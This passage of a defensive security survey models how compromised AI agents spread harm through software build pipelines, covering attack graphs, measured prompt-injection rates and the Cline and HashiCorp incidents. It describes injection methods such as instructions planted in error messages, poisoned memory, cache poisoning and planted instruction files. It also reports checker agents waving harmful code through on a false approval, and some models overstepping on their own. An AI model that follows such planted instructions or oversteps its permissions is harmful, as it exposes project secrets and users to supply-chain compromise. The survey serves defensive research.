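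The prompt-injection route initially scored 3.89, the highest value the formula allows. An attacker could gain control of what reached the model in five ways, the easiest of which was to take over a user's machine. Making that harder lowered the route's score only to 2.84, because the attacker could take over a user's account instead. Making all five harder lowered it to 1.62. Also requiring human approval for high-impact actions did not change the score, because the first stage was no harder than before.

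The researchers calculated the reductions from their assumptions about how each defence changes a rating, without attacking a real system. The reductions can therefore help to compare plans, but they don't measure actual protection. The scores also barely distinguish the risks before any defences were applied, since 13 of the 15 branches received the same overall severity, 7.5 out of 10. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this partly to having chosen only attacks that are easy to launch over a network.

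The method is also poorly suited to estimating blast radius because it leaves out spread into other systems. It doesn't account for the benefit of measures such as logging and replacing keys often, which limit the damage without making the first successful attack harder. These measures may be among the most useful defences in a pipeline.

Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use files, email and other tools, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as its model. They staged four attacks, and the graph reconstructed all of them. In one, the agent saved a harmful instruction to its long-term memory as if it were a user preference. In a later session, it retrieved the instruction and deleted its own workspace. Agent-BOM linked the deletion to the original message from the earlier session. In another attack, an add-on supposedly for weather reports read private configuration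 data and sent it to an outside address.

The study reports no detection or false-alarm rates, so it shows what the graph can represent but not how reliable an audit would be. The method also depends on complete and accurate logs. If the software doesn't log what an agent reads from memory, the route has a gap, and an attacker who could alter the logs could hide the whole route.

AgentLens has the strongest test results of the four designs. Lv and colleagues ran it on five widely used coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. It produced 70 candidate routes and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities by triggering them, 12 of which now have public vulnerability numbers. In one of those 12, Aider requested an internal cloud address that a project's documentation had presented as a normal reference. The user had to confirm the request, but neither the confirmation step nor the code behind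 it checked where the address led.

The tests confirmed 44 vulnerabilities for 70 modelled routes, or 63%, which is a rare indication of how often such routes work in practice. Each test stopped after five exchanges with the agent, so some of the other routes may also work.

As with MulVAL's workstations, counting weaknesses is a poor way to estimate reach. Goose had 303 nodes with possible weaknesses but only 12 candidate routes, while Aider had 60 such nodes and 19 routes. The graph also seems to help find real flaws. In a separate test on 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, AgentLens found 15, while its underlying model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, never found more than two on its own. But AgentLens missed a quarter of the known flaws, and nobody knows how many remain in the five coding agents.

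### When a node is a language model

An edge in MulVAL's example was a network connection, which a firewall can close, but an edge between agents may be only text. *INFA-Guard* (2026), which proposes a defence against malicious instructions that spread among agents, defines a multi-agent system as a graph whose edges are message channels. Each agent produces its answer from the user's query and the answers of the agents linked to it, so any of those answers could carry an attack.

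Such an edge is hard to remove because the agent needs it for its work. A triage agent, for example, has to read issues. An analyst can also easily overlook a text edge. Some of the flaws that AgentLens found involved text from project documentation, code comments or the responses of outside tools, none of which a network diagram would show. Memory makes these edges even harder to spot because they can connect two sessions that have no direct contact, as the delayed deletion in OpenClaw shows.

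A MulVAL rule either applies or doesn't, but a language model may also respond differently to the same text each time, so an injection that fails once may work on the next attempt. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a route is closed. For example, an attack with a hypothetical success rate of 20% would fail three independent tests in a row about 51% of the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Reachability estimates should keep the edge unless something outside the model blocks the attack.

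If the auditor is a model, its results can also vary between runs. Lv and colleagues kept Aider's graph fixed and generated new tests five times, and AgentLens confirmed seven or eight vulnerabilities each time. The count is fairly stable, but it measures how much the audit varies, not how often a given attack on Aider succeeds.

A model update can change the graph even if the rest of the system stays the same. This is clearest in ATAG, which ties each weakness to an exact model version. If the analyst replaces GPT-4o-mini with a model that has no records, the weaknesses disappear from the facts and the routes that depend on them disappear from the graph. The new model may be safer, or it may be untested. The 44 records cover 37 versions, so most versions have only one, and a missing record is little evidence that a model is safe. If the analyst instead assumes that the agent is compromised,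 as the previous section suggested for unknown flaws, the onward routes stay in the graph whichever model the agent uses.

Another way to depend less on uncertain rates is to look for sets of controls that block every modelled route. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) does this for compromises that lie dormant until a trigger activates them. Each set it lists closes all three of its modelled routes and needs every control in it to do so. In the earlier triage example, such a set would have to close both the cache route and the token route. The paper also includes a rule against presenting experiments on separate components as evidence of a complete attack. ATAG's route scores can lead to that mistake because they can multiply success rates from unrelated experiments.

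### Which graphs cover the pipeline

None of these designs traces a compromised agent through a build system to a published package. AgentLens examined Cline, among other agents, but it models only the agent's own code. The Cline release incident spread through the project's pipeline, so even a perfect audit of the agent's code would not have shown the route.

Wang and colleagues come closest to modeling agents and pipelines together. Their tool, TaintAWI, reads workflow files and builds a graph of triggers, jobs and steps, with edges for their execution order and the data they pass. It then traces text that outsiders control, such as an issue title, into an agent's prompt or through the agent's answer into a later script. TaintAWI reported 519 possible flaws in 13,392 agent workflows, and the researchers confirmed that 496 were exploitable under their assumptions. They reported 187 previously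 unknown cases to maintainers, who had accepted or fixed 24 of them when the paper appeared.

This shows that graph analysis works on real pipelines at scale. But Wang and colleagues describe the attacker's aims as actions such as changing files, running commands and calling GitHub's interfaces, and they exclude conventional cache and artifact poisoning. An analyst can use TaintAWI to find how an attacker could enter a workflow, but needs other rules to trace the damage from there to a release.

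*Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) provides many of those rules. It extends MulVAL to cover build environments, software artifacts and signing keys. In one example, an attacker exploits a flawed web server and takes over the machine. A piece of software then becomes malicious and compromises a second machine, which leads to the compromise of a build environment and more software. Finding the whole route requires both MulVAL's existing rules and the supply-chain rules. The example does not, however, start with an agent that follows a stranger's instructions.

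The table shows what each model covers.

| Model | AI agents | Build system | Secrets | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAG (Gandhi and colleagues) | Several linked agents | No | No | No |
| Attack-defence trees (Nagaraja and Bahsi) | One application | No | Stolen keys, as a way in | No |
| Agent-BOM (Li and colleagues) | One or more agents | No | Only data used in the recorded run | No |
| AgentLens (Lv and colleagues) | The code of one agent | No | Only those the agent can expose | No |
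| TaintAWI (Wang and colleagues) | Agents in workflows | Workflows, jobs and steps | Through the workflow's access | Not among the attacker's listed aims |
| Supply-chain extension of MulVAL (*Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs*) | Not in the example above | Yes | Signing keys | Spread of malicious software |

No published graph seems to join all four, although a company could have a private one. ATAG and the supply-chain extension both build on MulVAL, so they share a language for facts and rules. Combining their rules would still leave out much of what happens on a runner. *GitInject* found that the simulators it evaluated do not model the runner behaviour that decides whether an attack on a pipeline agent succeeds. Goel gives examples of routes a joined graph would need to include. An agent may find tokens in the logs of a workflow it started, or start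 several workflows in a sequence that avoids the approval normally required before deployment.

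## How likely an agent is to be turned, and to turn others

An attack graph shows where a compromised agent could go, but not how often an outsider manages to compromise one. Models such as ATAG use attack success rates from published tests for this. In a typical test, the agent gets an ordinary task, the tester puts an attacker's instructions somewhere the agent will read them, and a program checks whether the agent followed them. The success rate depends on what the tester counts as one attempt, what the attacker knows about the target and how many tries the attacker gets. It covers only outsiders' attacks, so it doesn't show how likely agents are to overstep on their own, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face intrusion.

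### What the laboratories measured

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives detailed figures for coding agents. These figures are for the previous version, since Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The attacker in these tests was Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that refines its attacks by trial and error. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 tries at each. Gray Swan then repeated the test with a stronger version of Shade, which it had trained on the same scenarios for longer and with more varied attacks.

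The table shows the share of all tries that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one try succeeded. Probes, an added safeguard, inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. All the models used extended thinking.

| Model | First attacker | First attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
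| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The first attacker compromised Opus 5 less than a third as often as Fable 5.1. Against the stronger attacker, Opus 5's rate rose 34-fold and exceeded Fable 5.1's. Opus 5 was the same model in both tests, so a rate of 2.68% in an attack graph would reflect the attacker as much as the agent.

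Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, because real attackers rarely know the target deployment and risk detection each time they try. This is reasonable for a private company's agent but less reassuring for an open-source project, whose workflow files are public and whose attackers sometimes study the target agent first, as Nakibly and Babo found.

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of fixed attacks, which it created with model developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Its 1,804 attacks come from public competitions and were chosen because they worked on several models, but nobody wrote them for the models in the reported results. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time overall against Fable 5.1, and 0.3% of the time in coding scenarios. Among other developers' models, the lowest overall rate was 9.2%, and most were between 24%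 and 53%. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers, while the others ran through public services that may or may not have had safeguards.

### Why the rate is not a constant

The published figures for Fable 5.1 in coding are 0.3% with 15 fixed attacks, 9.26% per try with a trained attacker, and 56.87% per try with a better-trained one.

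An agent's likelihood of being turned also depends on how the malicious text reaches it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content than when they came directly through the chat. A pipeline agent mostly faces attacks that come through tools and outside content.

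Results from one working environment also transfer poorly to another, and which environment is safer depends on the model. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 tries in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. Fable 5.1 shows the reverse pattern. Shade succeeded in 9.26% of tries in coding, but in only two of 2,800 (0.07%) when the model operated a graphical interface.

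### What repeated tries add

Suppose, as an invented example, that each try has a 5% chance of success and that tries are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

So a rate that looks low can still mean that a persistent attacker will probably get in. But tries are rarely independent, and measured rates usually climb more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model, again from a Gray Swan benchmark. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the tries had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

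Anthropic's coding results depart from the formula in the same way. The first attacker broke into 27 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5. At 2.68% per try, 200 independent tries would break a scenario more than 99% of the time, so the attacker should have broken into nearly all of them.

The likely reason is that an average mixes easy targets with hard ones. Suppose half of all projects have an agent that is compromised in 10% of attempts, and the other half have one that is never compromised. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 20 attempts on a randomly chosen project succeeds is now about 44% instead of 64%. That chance is 88% for a project in the first half and zero for one in the second. An attacker who can tell the two apart will target only the first half.

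For a single pipeline, the number of scenarios broken is often more informative than the share of tries that succeed. Probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but with 200 tries the attacker still broke into all 40 scenarios.

### Agents that fail together

Agents can also fail together. Suppose a coding agent and the agent that reviews its work each have a 10% chance of following a malicious instruction. If they fail independently, both follow it 1% of the time. If they run on the same model and the same text turns both, the figure could be as high as 10%, in which case the review adds no protection. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of failure, in which one compromised agent takes a harmful action and a second, which should have checked it,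 vouches for it.

Two agents can end up using the same model without their operators choosing it. When a request to Fable 5.1 triggers Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the first attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, 99% of those sent to Fable 5 and 57% of those sent to Opus 5, counting only requests that got a valid response. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 9.77% of the cases that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks were among those requests, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

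Two projects that picked different Claude models could thus have the same weak point. The zeros for Fable 5.1 may overstate its resistance, because the classifier decides which requests reach it, and those may have been easier to resist. There was also no such gap on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, where attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that fell back to the older model and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 handled alone.

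### CARI: one malicious backend, ten agents

These tests measure one agent at a time. In *CARI* (October 2026), Fu, Wu and colleagues studied what happens when several agents depend on one malicious service. Teams often divide their work so that one developer's agent has to call a service that another developer runs. If the call fails, the agent reads the error message to find out why. In a Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection (CARI) attack, the attacker controls the service and puts instructions in its error messages. The attacker can't access the victim agent's model, prompt, tools or files, and has to wait until the agent's own task leads it to call the service.

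The main experiment tested ten attacks on five models, using small to-do-list applications in four programming languages. The attacks included sending away credentials, installing an unwanted package and trapping the agent in a loop of retries. Each combination was run 15 times, and the attack succeeded in 2,845 of the 3,000 runs (94.8%). GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest attack success rate, at 86.3%. In the retry attack, successful runs that followed the longest loop used an average of 12 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), about 2,000 times the normal amount.

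The test conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers knew the agent's task and designed the failure it would meet. The service could repeat its instructions whenever the agent called again, so one run could contain several attempts. No human had to approve anything. None of the five models was among the strongest available at the time.

Part of the effect came from where the text appeared. The researchers delivered three of the attacks in different places without changing the wording, with 15 runs for each attack. GPT-5.4-mini followed the attacks 8.9% of the time in a help document, 35.6% in a log and 93.3% in a reply to its own failed call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. An agent that repairs failing tests constantly reads such replies and can't do its job if it ignores them.

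The models resisted attacks better inside commercial coding products than in the plain research software used in the main experiment. On the Python application, the attack success rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% for GPT-5.4-mini inside OpenAI's Codex, and from 98.0% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 inside Claude Code. Some of that resistance was easy to bypass. When the researchers changed only the wording of three attacks that had rarely or never worked on the two products, those attacks succeeded in 33% to 73% of runs.

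In Fu and colleagues' experiment on blast radius, one malicious developer controlled a backend that ten other developers' agents used. The backend had ten endpoints (addresses that accept requests), each set up for a different attack, and each agent called one of them during its task. Over 15 runs per model, the backend compromised an average of 84.7% of the agents running on GPT-5.4-mini, 98.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98.7% on Codestral-2508, a coding model from Mistral.

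The paper calls this share the blast radius, but the share leaves out most of what that term usually covers. Each compromised agent counts equally, whether it revealed a network address or sent away a private key. The share also excludes everything those agents could have reached afterwards. Every agent in the test called the malicious backend, so the share describes that backend's users, not a whole organisation.

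The result also adds little to the tests on single agents. If ten agents each face a different attack and don't affect one another, the average share compromised should match the average success rate of the ten attacks. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average attack success rates on the Python application were 84.7% and 98.0%, identical to the blast-radius figures. The design also can't show whether ten agents on one model would all fall to the same attack, since each faced a different one.

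In one of two smaller experiments, the service chose each new instruction based on what the agent had already done. The agent completed all three harmful steps in every run, with 15 runs for each of three models. An attack graph that multiplied separate success rates for the three steps would have underestimated this attacker's success if any of those rates was below 100%.

In the other, the attack spread from agent to agent. The first compromised agent copied the instructions into a new test, and a fresh agent ran that test and did the same. With all three models, the chain reached the fifth hop, the furthest the researchers tried. This shows that such spread is possible, but it doesn't give a general rate, because they used the network-address attack, which had succeeded in every run of the main experiment.

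A general warning about unsafe tool output helped little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still followed 94.7% of the attacks with this warning in its instructions, and GPT-5.4-mini followed 66.0%. A strict list of forbidden actions cut these figures to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the models then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of similar legitimate requests.

### RELAY-1: agents that verify but don't act

A common response to such results is to have other agents check the work. Sidot (2026), in *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, tested this in July with a simulated pipeline of five agents. The first triaged issues, the second wrote code, the third scanned it for security problems, the fourth reviewed it, and the fifth approved and deployed it. The agents ran on five different models from three providers. The attacker could only open an issue asking for a feature that would covertly send the project's secrets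 to an outside address.

Sidot registered the design before running the experiment and varied three conditions. The issue either made a crude request or added a false claim that the change already had internal approval. Each checking agent's instructions described it as either the only security control or one of several. The scanning agent was either present or absent. Most combinations had 20 runs, and there were 280 runs in all. A run counted as compromised if the simulated deployment contained code that would have sent the secrets out.

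With the scanner present, the crude request succeeded in 2 of 40 runs and the false approval in 4 of 40, a difference that chance could easily produce. Without the scanner, the false approval succeeded in 35% to 55% of runs. The highest rate, 11 of 20, occurred when the checkers had been told that others were checking too. With so few runs, the true rate in that case could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

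When given the false approval, the scanner let through about 80% of the harmful changes. The agents' notes show that they noticed the suspicious line and cited the approval as the reason to accept it. A separate tool that looked for dangerous code patterns flagged none of the 40 cases, because the code was ordinary and only its purpose was harmful.

So the agents verified, but often didn't act on what they found. The scanner still helped, partly because the coding agent sometimes cleaned up its code after the scanner flagged a problem. Removing the scanner raised the compromise rate at least threefold.

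Sidot had also expected agents, like people, to be less vigilant when other checks appeared to be in place. The scanner blocked 41% of the crude requests when it appeared to be the only control and 30% when it appeared to be one of several, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). Asking the scanner to explain its assessment had a clearer effect, raising its blocking rate from 20% to 44% when it appeared to be the only control, so measuring an agent's vigilance can change it.

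The study used one scenario and one assignment of models to roles. Sidot's firm makes the firewall that recorded the runs, so it has a commercial interest in the paper's recommendation of a control at the pipeline's entry. The data are public, however. The checkers came from three providers and still accepted the same false claim, so the popular defence of using models from several companies doesn't guarantee that the models fail independently.

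### The amplification factor

Sharma and colleagues propose measuring spread between agents with an amplification factor, α, which is the average number of new agents that each compromised agent compromises. They compare it to R₀ in epidemiology, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If α is above 1, the attack can spread faster and faster.

The model assigns each agent a probability of failing to reject malicious text from another agent whose output it trusts. If several compromised agents send text to the same agent, the model combines these probabilities using the OR rule for attack graphs.

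In a large network where every agent feeds four new ones, each with a 0.3 chance of being compromised (both figures invented), α is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The expected number of new compromises is 1.2 at the first hop, 1.44 at the second and 1.73 at the third, and keeps growing. If a safeguard halves the chance to 0.15, α drops to 0.6 and the expected total number of compromised agents, including the first, levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5. As with epidemics, a safeguard that stops only half of the transmissions can turn a spreading attack into one that dies out.

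The analogy is weaker for a pipeline, which may have five agents in a fixed order, because an attack runs out of agents before any exponential growth can show. Averages also mislead in small networks. Suppose one compromised agent feeds nine others and all nine become compromised. The ten agents have caused nine new compromises, an average of 0.9, which is below the supposed threshold even though every agent is compromised. The average ends below the threshold in any finite network once the attack is over, so α is informative only as a measure of early growth.

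Epidemiologists also distinguish contagion from outbreaks with a common source, such as a contaminated well. In CARI's ten-agent experiment, the common source was a single backend. It compromised up to ten agents, none of which passed anything on, so α between agents was zero even though the damage was nearly total. In the five-hop chain, each agent passed the instructions to exactly one successor, so α could not have exceeded 1 however the models behaved.

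An agent that restarts with the same model is as vulnerable as before, unlike a patient who recovers with some immunity, and it may read the same poisoned file again. Sharma and colleagues point out that an agent's summary may dilute a malicious instruction or rephrase it so that it gets past the next filter. Most importantly for blast radius, α does not account for differences in agents' permissions, and neither does ATAG's count of links.

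### Does adding agents raise the risk?

The evidence conflicts. In CARI's chain, an attack travels through agents that had no contact with the attacker, while in RELAY-1 an extra agent cut the number of compromises. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent systems, found the same division across the field. Some studies show malicious instructions copying themselves from agent to agent or surviving in shared memory. But the survey concludes that a given architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the models, their roles and what the system is meant to protect.

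Few experiments can show whether interaction between agents makes an attack worse, because few also run the same attack on a single agent. The survey identified 21 evaluations that could have made this comparison, and only six did. The other 15 show that an attack works on a group of agents, but not whether it would have worked just as well on one.

Pooling the published rates wouldn't help. Thirteen of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited calculate an attack success rate, but they count different events over different units, such as messages, agents or whole runs. A rate of 60% in one study may therefore measure something different from 60% in another. A single end-to-end rate also doesn't show where an attack stopped. RELAY-1's rate with the scanner present was 10%, even though most of the harmful changes got past the scanner. The rate would look the same if the first agent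 had rejected nearly every malicious issue.

The survey recommends reporting each stage separately, from the first malicious input to the final harm. An attack graph needs a separate figure like this for each edge. CARI's placement test and RELAY-1's blocking rates come close to providing these figures for a few edges, but both use simulated targets rather than a real build system with its caches, tokens and release jobs.

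## From the agent into the build system

A compromised triage agent that can only label issues does little damage on its own. How much further an attacker gets depends on what the agent's workflow shares with the rest of the pipeline, which may include an access token, the ability to start other workflows, stored files or a runner. In an attack graph, each is a possible edge from "the attacker controls the agent" to "the attacker controls another workflow".

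### What links an agent to other workflows

The access token is the most direct link. The link exists if the agent can use the token and the token can change something another workflow depends on, such as a branch or a release. An analyst records these conditions as two facts joined by an AND node. The first condition is easy to misjudge. *GitInject* found that GitHub's standard step for copying a repository onto a runner also leaves the token in a file there, so an agent with a shell may be able to read the token even if the maintainer never meant to provide it.

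A trigger links the agent to another workflow if an action the agent can take, such as pushing a commit or adding a label, starts that workflow. A push with the job's own token normally starts no workflow, but the same push from a separate account may start a release job. The graph must therefore record whose credentials the agent uses.

The trigger also affects what the second workflow receives. When an outsider opens a pull request from a fork, GitHub withholds the project's secrets from the usual pull-request workflow. Maintainers can choose another trigger that supplies them, and *GitInject* switched Google's sample workflow to that trigger for its tests. Its results for stealing that workflow's secrets therefore apply only to projects that use the same trigger.

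Stored files can link two workflows even if neither starts the other. An attack can spread through a cache only if the agent's workflow can write to it and the other workflow restores the planted entry and runs its contents. The two workflows must also share a cache scope, usually a branch. These conditions all feed one AND node, so removing any of them removes the edge. A build artifact similarly links two jobs if the agent can alter it and a later job runs or publishes it.

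An agent's answer can also carry an attack. In 419 of the 496 flaws that Wang and colleagues confirmed, outside text could influence a model's answer, which a later script used. Their tool, TaintAWI, treats the answer as attacker-controlled whenever outside text reaches the prompt. This overstates the risk when a model resists the attack, but without this assumption the tool would have found only 103 of the 496 flaws.

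Instruction files are a less obvious link between agents. Many coding agents load a file of project instructions from the repository, and a review agent may load it from the branch it is reviewing. *GitInject* tried two attacks through such files on nine models, and both worked on seven of them. On those seven models, the same text failed in ten of 14 comparisons when it was in the pull request's description instead. An outsider supplied the file in these tests, but a compromised coding agent with write access to a branch could plant one for the reviewer.

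Finally, jobs may share a runner. If maintainers reuse a project's own runner without wiping it, one job can leave behind a program that affects the next. The analyst can model this in much the same way that MulVAL models a workstation that runs files from a compromised server. GitHub's runners avoid this problem by giving each job a fresh machine. But even on a fresh machine, the steps within one job share files and running programs, so an agent may find credentials that another step left there.

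Reading the configuration is often not enough to tell which edges are real. *GitInject* tested 69 possible attack channels on live GitHub runners, and 14 worked. It deliberately included channels that the runner was expected to block, so 14 in 69 is not a general success rate. A simulator called AgentDojo predicted that 12 would work, but was right about only four of them and missed the other ten that worked. Two other simulators predicted that none would work, and still agreed with the live results 80% of the time because most channels failed. An untested graph may similarly include false routes and miss real ones.

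### Pipelines as privilege amplifiers

In his May 2026 analysis, Goel assumes that the platform works as designed and that the agent is well-meaning but fallible. Privilege amplification is still possible because the sandbox restricts only the agent's process, not the workflows the agent starts.

If a deployment job always builds code that a person has reviewed, an agent that starts it mostly causes an unplanned deployment. The amplification becomes serious if the agent can also influence what the job runs, for example by writing a script it uses, or can read secrets from its logs. The graph should record these abilities separately from the permission to start the job, because an analyst who records only that permission will overestimate some routes. An analysis that stops at the sandbox will miss the amplification entirely.

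In one scenario in Goel's experiment, a pipeline script leaked secrets in all ten runs without a defence and in none of the ten runs with a policy check. Filtering malicious instructions out of repository files worked less well, reducing unsafe runs from nine in ten to five in ten. The scenarios were synthetic, so the rates are weak evidence about real pipelines. Still, the difference is to be expected, because a policy check can block a forbidden action without recognising the text that prompted it.

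An agent may not need permission to start the more privileged job. Many release workflows run on a schedule, so an attacker who has planted malicious content in a shared cache can wait for the next run.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a separate agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to triage issues in Cline's own repository. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by opening an issue. The agent could run shell commands, and its token let it read the repository and write to issues but not change code.

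The triage workflow had no publishing secrets, but it ran on the main branch, where it shared a cache scope with the nightly release workflow, which did. Both workflows also used the same name for the cache that held their downloaded packages (Willison, 2026). A list of the triage workflow's direct permissions would therefore have understated its blast radius.

In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan described how an attacker could combine these permissions. A malicious issue would give the attacker control of the triage job, which could write to the cache. The nightly job would then restore the attacker's files from the cache and run them, giving the attacker control of a job that held the publishing tokens.

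GitHub doesn't allow anyone to overwrite a cache entry, and the triage agent's token couldn't delete one. However, GitHub discards older entries when a repository exceeds its storage limit, so an attacker could force out the genuine files and replace them. The production release workflow didn't use the cache and required a maintainer's approval, but these protections didn't contain the damage because the nightly job's tokens could also publish production versions.

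Khan demonstrated only the start of this route on Cline's setup. In a copy of the repository, the triage agent ran his code in every attempt. He worked out the remaining steps from Cline's workflow files and from his earlier research, where he had used the same cache technique on other projects.

Cline confirmed the flaw and explained what went wrong afterwards. Khan had reported it on 1 January, but the company did not act until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The page that staff used to check their work showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

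On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The only change was an added step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent, without the user's consent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the editor extensions were not affected.

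How this person obtained the token remains unconfirmed. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly release runs between 31 January and 3 February, and they showed a trace that his own public cache-poisoning tool leaves. On 10 February, someone anonymously emailed him, claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, a store for editor extensions. This evidence suggests that someone poisoned the cache and stole the tokens before Cline closed the route. It doesn't prove that they got in through the triage agent, which Khan called only the most obvious path, or that the person who emailed him published the release.

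Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the publisher exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. The summary in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses "reportedly", which fits the evidence better. This uncertainty matters for counting attacks that began with an AI agent, but less for estimating blast radius, because the route from the agent to the publishing tokens was open for seven weeks whether or not anyone used it.

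### The HashiCorp bot accounts

On 5 December 2026, an attacker used two automation accounts to steal secrets from HashiCorp, which makes the infrastructure tools Terraform and Vault. One account automated Vault releases, and the other copied documentation between repositories. Neither was an AI agent, but both could write to branches, as many coding agents can, and that access was enough to expose the secrets.

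*Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories* (Singh, 2026) reconstructs the attack from GitHub's public records. Over about six hours, the two bot accounts pushed malicious code to 12 repositories. In eight of them, the attacker added a new workflow on a branch, and it ran with access to the repository's secrets. In two others, the attacker added test code to a pull request, and the project's existing test job ran it. Nobody merged any of the code. Rules protecting the main branch could not have stopped the attack, because it didn't need to change that branch.

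The workflow in the Vault repository gave its access token no permissions but still received eight secrets. Token permissions and access to secrets are separate, so removing one does not remove the other.

Some limits slowed the attacker. When connections to an outside server timed out, the attacker found another network route. Later, the attacker also put secrets into build artifacts and job logs, where network restrictions don't apply. ThreatRoundup's *HashiCorp’s Own Bots Were Turned on Its Release Signing Keys* (2026) lists several limits that worked. HashiCorp's internal secret store rejected the attacker's logins, Amazon's cloud service rejected some requests for access, and GitHub held back some runs as suspicious.

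The security firm Aikido first made the incident public on 7 December in *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk*. Aikido found that credentials, apparently including release keys, had left the pipelines of at least six repositories. Singh found proof that secrets from four repositories had reached the attacker's servers, and that release and signing credentials from a fifth had gone into artifacts. The counts probably differ partly because Aikido includes secrets that left through artifacts and logs.

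The same day, HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-64* (2026) said the company had found no evidence so far of compromised releases. HashiCorp restricted new releases while it investigated and replaced the affected credentials. It did not explain how the attacker had gained control of the two accounts.

The Cline attack route needed a cache because the triage agent could not change code. HashiCorp's bots could reach secrets with a single push. A coding agent could do the same if it pushed through an account with similar access, but normally not if it used its job's own token, because that push would not start the workflow it added.

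Other attackers have used pushed code to reach secrets on a much larger scale. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) reports the security firm Socket's finding that more than 500 GitHub accounts have added secret-stealing workflows to tens of thousands of repositories since 7 October. The number of repositories does not show how many secrets the attackers obtained, since some repositories may have had none.

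### What workflow scanners find and miss

Workflow scanners check a project's files for dangerous patterns before an attack. Wang and colleagues compared TaintAWI with four other scanners on the same 13,392 workflows. The last column shows how many of the 496 confirmed flaws each scanner found.

| Scanner | Method | Alerts | Confirmed flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | Looks for AI-related keywords and outside text | 2,079 | 78 |
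| Aikido's OpenGrep rules | Matches known risky patterns | 1,658 | 73 |
| Argus | Traces data through workflows | 831 | 66 |
| CodeQL | Traces data through workflows | 1,486 | 76 |
| TaintAWI | Also traces data through model answers | 519 | 496 |

The other scanners found between 66 and 78 of the 103 flaws where outside text went straight into an agent's prompt. They found none of the routes that continued through a model's answer into a later script. Wang and colleagues gave Argus and CodeQL a list of agent prompts to watch, so those two would probably have done worse with their original settings.

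The comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 flaws came from its own alerts. To look for flaws it had missed, the researchers checked 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised and found 13 flaws, or about 3%. The other scanners raised thousands of such alerts, so TaintAWI may have missed dozens of flaws or more.

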